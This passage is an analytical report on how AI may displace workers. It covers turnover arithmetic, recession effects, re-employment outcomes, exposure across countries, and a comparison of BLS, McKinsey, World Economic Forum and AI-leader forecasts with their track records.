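**Contracts and pay norms.** Employers rarely cut the pay of current staff, because contracts may prevent it and staff would resent it. They can freeze pay instead. With inflation at 3 percent, a two-year freeze lowers real pay by almost 6 percent. Starting pay should change sooner because employers can set it for each new hire, and Azar and colleagues found that it did. But slow pay-setting can't fully explain the Danish result, because most workers in the occupations studied negotiate with their employers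 every year. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may accept unchanged pay because AI makes their work easier or more engaging.

Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if lower-paid workers leave. Suppose a software firm has ten senior developers earning $120,000 and ten juniors earning $60,000, for an average of $90,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 11 percent to $100,000. This could explain part of the 16.7 percent rise in average weekly pay that the Dallas Fed found in computer systems design since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. It could also explain part of the rise in bookkeepers' pay since 1980, if the lowest-paid bookkeepers lost their jobs first.

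The payroll study's base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. These payments tend to be largest in well-paid, highly exposed jobs. OEWS also leaves out many bonuses, including those not tied to output. If a bank halved its analysts' year-end bonuses, the cut would not appear in either source.

**Freelance rates.** Freelancers agree a price for each job, so their rates should respond before salaries do. A salaried translator might notice the pressure only at the next pay review, or when the employer sends the work to a freelancer. But neither the payroll study nor OEWS covers self-employed people. Siddiq and Zhang found a shift towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork, which lowers the average price clients pay even if no freelancer cuts their rate.

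## How uneven displacement could be across fields and workers

US bookkeeping lost 31 percent of its jobs between 1980 and 2018, or about 1 percent a year. At that pace, employers can shrink an occupation by hiring slightly fewer people than leave it. If AI removed the same share of jobs in two years, employers would have to dismiss people. Workers in two occupations equally exposed to AI can fare very differently, depending on how fast each occupation shrinks and what other jobs its workers can move into.

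### Turnover and the speed of a decline

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, a tenth of them leave each year, and AI eventually removes 300 posts. Normally, employers would hire 100 people a year to replace those who leave. The table shows what happens if they cut the same number of posts every year and dismiss people only when too few leave:

| Length of decline | Posts cut per year | People hired | Hires without AI | Layoffs |
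|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 20 | 990 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 5 years | 60 | 140 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 years | 150 | 0 | 200 | 115 |

In the first year of the fifteen-year decline, employers hire 80 people instead of 100, which few applicants would notice. In the five-year decline, they still lay nobody off, but almost three quarters of the usual openings disappear. Newcomers then bear the whole loss, even if AI does junior and senior work equally well. The 19 percent employment gap among young US workers therefore doesn't prove that AI is better at beginners' tasks.

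If employers stop hiring altogether, the time an occupation needs to shrink without layoffs is:

years = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − q)

Here *d* is the share of jobs that must be eliminated and *q* is the share of workers who leave each year. A 30 percent decline takes 1.2 years if 25 percent of workers leave each year, 3.4 years if 10 percent leave, and 8.7 years if 4 percent leave.

AI can cause more layoffs in secure jobs that people rarely leave than in jobs with high turnover, even if it removes the same share of both. In a hypothetical case, a quarter of call centre staff and 4 percent of compliance officers leave each year, and AI removes 30 percent of both groups' jobs in two years. For every 1,000 workers, the call centres would dismiss nobody and still hire about 160 people, while the compliance departments would have to dismiss 226.

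These examples assume that people keep leaving at the usual rate. But many who leave one call centre join another, and they can't do that if every call centre has stopped hiring. US payroll records already show lower separation rates since 2022. If the share leaving each year fell from 10 to 6 percent, cutting staff by 30 percent without layoffs would take 5.8 years instead of 3.4.

### Why job losses bunch in recessions

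The investment bank Goldman Sachs examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies hit hard, including file clerks, travel agents and proofreaders. These occupations lost an average of 25 percent of their jobs in five years, and photo processors lost almost 60 percent, according to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. A hiring freeze alone would have produced the average decline if 5.6 percent of workers left each year. But most of the decline came from more people leaving their jobs, willingly or not. Annual separation rates rose in 19 of the occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

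That is the reverse of the pattern among young US workers since 2022, where weaker hiring accounts for the gap. Goldman chose the occupations that technology had hit hardest, so they are closer to a worst case than a typical one. Some workers may also have resigned because they saw no future in the job. Or AI's effect may still be small enough for employers to handle by hiring less.

Routine jobs such as secretary and machine operator kept a stable share of US employment while the economy grew, then lost share in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 without regaining it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports these Goldman data in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In the 25 occupations, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore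 go with an extra fall of about 12 percent.

A decline that looks gradual over fifteen years can therefore consist of long quiet periods and a few bad years. The low number of layoffs in 2026 is weak evidence of how employers will behave in the next recession. People also resign less often when jobs are scarce, so employers could make fewer of their cuts by leaving vacancies unfilled, just when they wanted to cut more jobs.

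### When other fields shrink at the same time

Suppose there are 1,000 claims clerks, 1,000 bookkeepers and 1,000 payroll clerks, and any of them could do the other two jobs. If only the claims clerks go through the two-year decline in the table, 115 of them lose their jobs while the other two occupations have 400 vacancies. Those 115 would have to compete with the usual applicants, but most could probably find similar work.

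If all three occupations shrink together, 345 people lose their jobs and there are no openings in any of them. AI's direct effect on claims clerks is no greater than before, but every dismissed clerk now has to find a different kind of work, as do the 600 newcomers who would normally have entered these occupations.

AI poses a greater risk of several occupations declining at once than a machine built for one purpose does. Digital cameras eliminated photo processing but didn't affect bookkeeping, whereas one language model can do tasks from both claims handling and payroll. According to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), highly exposed jobs tend to be at the centre of the network of moves that people make between occupations. A shock to them can therefore spread to related jobs that AI doesn't directly affect. Manual, care and craft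 jobs are at the edge of this network, which shields them from some of the spillover but also means that few office workers have an easy route into them.

Firms adopt AI at different speeds, which could stagger job losses even if AI becomes able to do many occupations' tasks at once. So far, the mix of US occupations has changed about as fast as it did after computers spread commercially in 1984 and the internet in 1996. Brookings found that the pace has not increased since ChatGPT's release, and that the mix shifted much more in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s.

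The economy may also have been lucky. Goldman's Peng and Walker call the first stage of AI deployment "fortuitously timed" because the most exposed occupations were short of workers, according to the Miami Herald. The newspaper's columnist remembers 2022 differently, with hospitals short of nurses while technology firms had more applicants than jobs. If the exposed occupations had unfilled jobs, AI could take over work that nobody was doing. But if the shortages were in fields like nursing, a laid-off programmer would need years of training to fill one of those jobs.

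The jobs that AI creates may not suit the workers it displaces. Goldman counts 319,000 new construction jobs in building data centres, compared with 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). But few dismissed claims clerks can wire a data centre, and much of the construction work ends when the building is finished.

### Where displaced workers have gone

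In October 2026, Goldman published early evidence on people who lost jobs exposed to AI. The bank analysed more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, using a US government survey, held every two years, of people who lost a job involuntarily in the previous three years.

Workers displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. That second figure needs caution because the latest survey describes people's situation in January 2026, so only those who lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. Some workers in exposed jobs may also have been displaced for reasons other than AI.

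The new job also tends to be exposed to AI, according to the article's summary. Some of that would happen by chance, because office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of US employment (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *The Jagged Global Economy*). People also look for work that uses the skills they have. A claims clerk who quickly finds work as a payroll clerk may have to search again when payroll software improves.

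Earlier waves of technology had similar effects. In a study covering four decades, Goldman found that when displaced workers found new jobs, those from technology-disrupted occupations had real earnings losses more than 3 percent larger than those from more stable fields. Fortune (2026) reports that many moved into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and social skills, because technology had lowered the value of their existing skills. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, reports that the effects were worse for people who lost their jobs in a recession, and that displaced workers also bought homes later and were less likely to marry.

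Displaced workers in general have also become less likely to match their old pay when they find new jobs. Among those who had held a full-time job for at least three years, lost it between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49 percent earned as much as before or more. In the previous survey, covering 2021 to 2023, the figure was 62 percent. The drop may not be due to AI, because employers were unusually short of staff during part of the earlier period.

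### Who can change jobs most easily

People who are equally exposed to AI may not cope equally well with losing their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) combines exposure with workers' capacity to adapt, taking into account their savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, and how many jobs are available locally.

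Goldman found that among displaced workers aged 35 and over, those from exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than others to return to full-time work. The gap was three weeks for younger workers. An extra month of searching is manageable for someone with half a year's savings, but can mean missed rent for someone with none. In earlier waves of technological displacement, people who had spent less time in the lost job did better, probably because their skills were less specific to it. City dwellers displaced by technology lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as workers it displaced elsewhere.

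An older clerical worker with small savings in a small town combines high exposure with low capacity to adapt. A 30-year-old software developer in a large city may be equally exposed but has more options for other work. The measure could still overstate the developer's capacity to adapt if many fields shrink together, because transferable skills help less when the occupations they transfer to have also stopped hiring.

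Older workers who lose a job have more trouble finding another, while younger workers have more trouble getting their first job. Both findings can be true because Goldman's survey covers only people who had a job to lose. The age gap in re-employment is much wider than AI alone could explain. Among all US workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

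Workers with degrees tend to be both more exposed to AI and more able to adapt. After earlier technological changes, displaced graduates lost about half as much income over ten years as other displaced workers. But those graduates could often move into expanding office professions, which AI may now affect. Goldman considers it too early to say whether education will protect workers as much this time.

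**Sex.** Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries for which Murugan and colleagues could compare them, mainly because more women work in office and sales jobs. In the Philippines, the average exposure score is 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. India and Pakistan are among the exceptions, because more working women there are in farming and household businesses. Their low exposure is not much of an advantage, because it reflects a lack of access to office jobs.

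Clerical jobs exist in almost every town, so losses would be spread across regions. Brookings contrasts this with the "China shock", in which growing imports from China hit some local labour markets far harder than others. Spreading the losses should make it easier for people to find other work without moving. It would help less if office jobs declined everywhere at once, because no region would have many office vacancies to move to.

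### Exposure in rich and poor countries

To compare countries, Murugan and colleagues multiplied each occupation's exposure score by its share of national employment and added up the results. If half a country's workers had jobs scored 0.5 and the other half had jobs scored 0.1, national exposure would be 0.30. Across 141 countries, exposure ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector. The share of white-collar workers alone explained 91 percent of the variation.

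The United States and India show how much the mix of work differs:

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Office and knowledge work, share of jobs | 61% | 14% |
| Agriculture, share of jobs | 0.4% | 35% |
| White-collar work, share of all wages | 74.2% | 30.4% |
| Average monthly white-collar pay, adjusted for local prices | $7,778 | $1,740 |

If AI removed 30 percent of white-collar jobs in the United States and India, the United States would lose about 18 percent of all its jobs and India about 4 percent. Total wages would fall by 22 percent in the United States and 9 percent in India, so the effect on India's economy would be larger than the job losses alone suggest. An Indian office worker who lost a job would also have far fewer similar jobs to apply for, relative to the size of the workforce.

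Lower pay gives Indian employers less reason to automate, at least for work they sell at home. Call centres that serve foreign customers are more exposed, because the client can compare their price directly with that of AI. Murugan and colleagues warn that losing this work to AI would hit India and the Philippines especially hard because they have so many call centre workers. But all office work makes up only 14 percent of employment in India, so the losses would barely show in national figures, even though they would be severe for the workers affected.

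Call centre employment is 39 percent below its historical trend in the United States, 33 percent below in Canada and 27 percent below in Germany, according to Goldman figures reported by the Chinese news site ifeng in *华尔街投行巨头揭露AI正悄悄吃掉这些岗位* (2026). Some of that work may have moved to lower-wage countries, which would delay job losses there and perhaps make them more sudden later.

Among firms, AI use differs less between rich and poor countries than exposure might suggest. Goldman puts adoption at 15 to 20 percent in advanced economies and 10 to 15 percent in emerging markets. Personal use varies far more. In Murugan and colleagues' data, a country with 0.10 higher exposure has about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. But once they accounted for national income and the share of white-collar workers, exposure added almost nothing to the prediction of use. Use may be higher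 in richer countries because they have better internet access and more money to spend on AI.

The comparison also assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. The underlying scores come partly from 1,640 workers who judged tasks taken from Polish job descriptions. The work of a clerk in Burundi who keeps records on paper may be much harder to automate than that of a clerk in Warsaw. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing from the comparison because they lack suitable employment data.

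Job losses in one country can also reduce incomes in another. Money sent home by workers abroad equals almost 48 percent of Tajikistan's GDP, and most of it comes from Russia, where exposure to AI is higher. Murugan and colleagues raise Tajikistan's exposure from 0.22 to 0.30 to account for this. The adjustment uses the average exposure of the countries where migrants work, not of the jobs they do there. If most Tajik migrants in Russia work in construction, the adjustment overstates the risk AI poses to their families' income.

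## Forecasts of which jobs go first and how soon

Most forecasters expect clerical jobs to shrink before other jobs do, but they disagree widely about how fast. Forecasts for US office jobs range from a loss of about 4 percent in ten years to a loss of half of entry-level jobs in five years.

### Official projections

Every year, BLS projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead. Its staff first project the labour force and the economy, then employment in each industry, which they divide among occupations. They mostly extend past trends, and adjust them for AI only where they find convincing evidence of a change.

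In its latest *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035, to 176.2 million jobs. Office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, the steepest decline of the 22 major groups, and sales jobs will fall by 1.4 percent, according to the projections. Healthcare support is projected to grow by 13.3 percent, and computer and mathematical work, which had the highest exposure score of any group in 2023, by 7.3 percent.

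The fastest declines are in small occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Fastest declining occupations* lists typists (−34 percent), data entry keyers (−26 percent) and telemarketers (−21 percent). AI is only part of the reason. TechInformed notes that BLS expects companies to need fewer switchboard operators because of automated phone systems, and fewer data entry keyers because of AI, mobile data capture and text-recognition software.

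These figures assume that technology advances at its historical pace and that the economy is at full employment in 2035, according to a technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Employment Projections*. Because BLS assumes full employment, it can't predict mass unemployment by this method. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projections would show more output and exactly the same number of jobs. BLS acknowledges in the note that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

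The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has already lowered its growth projection for software developers. It projected growth of 17.9 percent for 2023–2033, then 16 percent for 2024–2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* now gives a figure of 10 percent. BLS still expects strong demand for developers because AI products, connected devices and computer security need more software.

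The projection for customer service looks like the weakest of the large ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a 5.3 percent loss of jobs over the decade, but the Daily Herald reports a 4.8 percent fall in the year to May 2025 alone. That figure comes from the BLS workplace survey, which is a poor guide to year-to-year changes. Even so, the decline would have to slow to about a ninth of that pace for the projection to come true.

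The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) finds that exposed professional jobs such as accounting and engineering will grow while exposed clerical jobs shrink. The paper takes its growth figures from BLS's 2023–33 projections, so it is not independent evidence for BLS's forecasts.

### Consultancy models and employer surveys

*Workforce in motion*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), combines estimates of which work machines could do, how fast employers will adopt them and how much demand for labour will grow for other reasons, such as ageing and construction. Its main result is that about 11 million US workers may need a new occupation by 2035, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on the pace of adoption and its effect on labour demand.

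McKinsey expects far fewer people to need a new occupation than the amount of work that could be automated might suggest. More than half of US work hours could be automated by 2035, including about 80 percent in office support, according to Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*. The 11 million people expected to need a new occupation are about 7 percent of US employees, so half of all hours is equivalent to roughly 79 million jobs. McKinsey expects automation to reduce labour demand by only 36 million jobs, and growth elsewhere to add about 41 million. The 11 million are equivalent to about 14 percent of the hours that could be automated, and not all of them will end up unemployed.

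Displaced workers' chances of finding work depend on whether growth creates those 41 million jobs, as assumed, and whether the workers can do them. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, reports that about 770,000 people a year would have to move into an entirely different field, 3.6 times the historical average. Slightly more people did so each year between 2019 and 2022, without lasting damage, but employers were unusually short of staff for part of that time.

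Three years earlier, McKinsey expected 12 million people to change occupation by 2030, with demand falling by 18 percent for office support and 13 percent for customer service (Fortune, 2023). Its report *A new future of work* estimated that up to 30 percent of work hours could be automated by 2030. The firm now expects far more automation, partly because it looks five years further ahead, but it expects about the same number of people to change occupation over that longer period, so the disruption would be slower.

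The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) instead draws on a survey of more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies. It estimates that 217 million jobs will appear worldwide by 2032 and 128 million will disappear, for reasons that include demographic change, trade and energy as well as technology. The losses equal almost 9 percent of today's jobs.

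Employers expect AI to create more jobs than any other trend and also to displace more, for a net gain of only 0.4 million. That gain is the small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so slightly different answers from employers could turn it into a loss. The estimate also assumes that the surveyed companies, which are mostly large and employ less than 2 percent of the world's workers, are representative of other employers.

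The employers expect the largest job losses among cashiers, stock clerks and administrative assistants. They also think many workers will have trouble moving to a job that isn't declining, because 44 percent of the jobs most similar to a declining one are declining too. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected a much milder effect, with AI cutting employment at their own firms by 0.7 percent by late 2028.

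### Surveys of forecasters and AI researchers

Surveys collect AI researchers' judgements, which depend heavily on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One group's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group was asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and its combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

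An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap of almost 70 years suggests that people think of different obstacles for a job than for a task. Both questions were about feasibility, so neither date is a forecast of when people will lose work.

Other surveys cover nearer events, which are easier to check. On LEAP, a forecasting panel of experts, skilled amateur forecasters and members of the public, most participants expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the actual figure at 5.7 percent. Todd, a writer on AI who took part in the panel, forecast 12 percent by 2027 and thinks that could still happen. That looks doubtful, since workers used AI for 5.3 percent of their hours in August 2026, according to Harvard University's tracker.

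### Predictions by AI company leaders

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Amodei knows more than most people about coming models, but he did not publish a calculation that derives those numbers from the models' abilities. The prediction depends on employers replacing junior staff almost as soon as AI can do their work.

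US payroll records give a rough idea of how much faster the decline would have to be. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 3 percent a year. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14 percent a year after June 2026. Unemployment would also have to rise from 4 percent to at least 10 percent.

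Other business leaders who expect equally powerful AI draw different conclusions. According to a Fortune headline, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos predicted in October 2026 that AI would lead to a three-day working week and more single-income households, and that employers would struggle to hire. In that future, richer households choose to work less, so workers rather than jobs are scarce. Amodei and Bezos disagree about what people and employers will do with AI, which better tests of AI models can't settle.

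### Where the forecasts agree

This table sorts the forecasts by the year each can be checked. All are for the United States except the World Economic Forum's, which are global.

| Occupation group | By 2030 | By 2032 (World Economic Forum) | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | −18% (McKinsey, 2023) | Among the largest losses | −4.0% (BLS); large decline (McKinsey) |
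| Entry-level office jobs | Up to −50% (Amodei) | | |
| Customer service | −13% (McKinsey, 2023) | | −5.3% (BLS) |
| Telemarketers | | Among the fastest declines | −21% (BLS) |
| Cashiers | | Among the largest losses | −6.5% (BLS) |
| Web developers | | Among the fastest declines | +4% (BLS) |
| Software testers | | Among the fastest declines | +6% (BLS) |
| Software developers | | | +10% (BLS) |
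| Transport | | | Decline (McKinsey); industry +3.1% (BLS) |
| Healthcare | +5.5 million jobs (McKinsey, 2023) | Nursing among the largest gains | +8.0% for practitioners (BLS); growth (McKinsey) |

Forecasts agree most that clerical and telephone work will shrink and healthcare will grow. But a forecaster who ignored AI could have produced much the same ranking, because several clerical occupations were already shrinking before generative AI and an ageing population needs more care regardless.

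Web developers and software testers are a better test because AI can already do much of their work, and employers and BLS expect opposite results. BLS assumes that demand for software will outgrow the labour that AI saves, while employers apparently don't. McKinsey and BLS also disagree about transport, but their forecasts are less directly comparable because McKinsey's covers drivers and other transport occupations, while the BLS figure covers everyone who works in the industry.

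The forecasts for office work differ much more on speed. BLS's figure works out to a loss of 0.4 percent a year, McKinsey's 2023 forecast to 2.5 to 3 percent, and Amodei's to 13 percent if the losses take the full five years.

Different assumptions about adoption are enough to produce this whole range. Take an office occupation in which AI can do 80 percent of the work, as McKinsey expects by 2035, and apply the earlier employment formula with free AI:

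| Share of the work at firms that adopt AI | Jobs lost if demand doesn't grow | Jobs lost at a price elasticity of 0.5 | Jobs lost at an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | None |
| 41% | 33% | 18% | None |
| 94% | 75% | 50% | None |

The middle column reproduces all three forecasts using the same assumption about AI capability. None of the forecasters used this formula, and they also differ about capability, since BLS assumes that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace. But two people could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether an occupation will lose 4 percent of its jobs or half of them.

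### The offshoring forecast

Economists have made similar forecasts about offshoring. In 2007 Alan Blinder of Princeton University estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs could be moved abroad, either already or within a decade or two. He rated each occupation by whether people could deliver its services from a distance without much loss of quality, and computer programmers ranked as the easiest to offshore.

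Blinder's estimate alarmed many people, but the mass job losses it seemed to suggest did not follow. Massenkoff and McCrory note that most of the vulnerable occupations had healthy employment growth a decade later. Blinder said that he was counting jobs that could move abroad, so his figure, like an exposure score, measured potential change. Employers still had to find suitable workers abroad, manage them across time zones and judge whether the saving was worth the trouble.

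Offshoring differs from AI in two ways. As companies hire more people in India, wages there rise and the saving shrinks, whereas wider use of AI doesn't make it more expensive in the same way. AI also keeps improving at the tasks it does badly. The offshoring record is therefore a good reason not to assume that jobs will be lost just because they could be done elsewhere, but it doesn't show that AI's effect will be equally small.

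Forecasts about AI have made the same jump. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is the best-known case, and he has since admitted it was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026).

### Most forecasters expected too little of AI

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

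| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
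| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effect on employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

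If that rule also held for jobs, Amodei's five-year limit would become five to 15 years, or 2030 to 2040. But Todd derived the rule mainly from predictions about what AI can do, and there is little reason to think leaders of AI companies are as good at predicting how insurers and law firms will behave.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The forecasts were about 13 percentage points too low for computer use and about 20 points too low for cybersecurity. Forecasters therefore seem reasonably accurate a year ahead, and their larger errors are again underestimates.

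### How both errors can be true

A forecast of job losses combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how much of that will turn into lost jobs. Suppose someone in 2023 expected AI to be able to do 30 percent of an occupation's work by 2026, and half of that to turn into job losses. They would have forecast that 15 percent of the jobs would be lost. If AI can do 60 percent of the work but only a twentieth of that has turned into job losses, the actual loss is 3 percent. The forecast of job losses would be five times too high, even though it assumed AI could do only half as much as it can.

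Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, if read as a forecast of job losses, was wrong in two ways. They rated writers and mathematicians as very unlikely to be computerised, yet AI now writes routine texts and proves famous theorems. And most of the US employment they put at high risk still exists.

People make the second error when they consider only a job's main task, or when they ignore slow adoption and growing demand. Todd and most other forecasters on the panel avoided this error by predicting that most of the economy would carry on much as before, even though they expected AI to improve quickly.

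But the predicted job losses may still happen. Blinder's estimate has had almost two decades to come true, while ChatGPT is four years old and capable agents are much newer. If the losses haven't happened mainly because adoption is slow, forecasts that were wrong for 2026 could be roughly right for 2032. Most of the losses will never happen if the main reasons are instead that demand is growing and that some tasks need a person.

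Employment in customer service should help distinguish these explanations before most of the forecasts reach their target dates. AI can handle many of the enquiries, firms have adopted it widely, and customers are unlikely to call much more often just because answering them is cheaper. If employment there keeps falling by 4 or 5 percent a year, McKinsey's 2023 forecast for 2030 will have underestimated the decline. BLS will have to decide how much weight to give that decline in its next projections, due in 2027.
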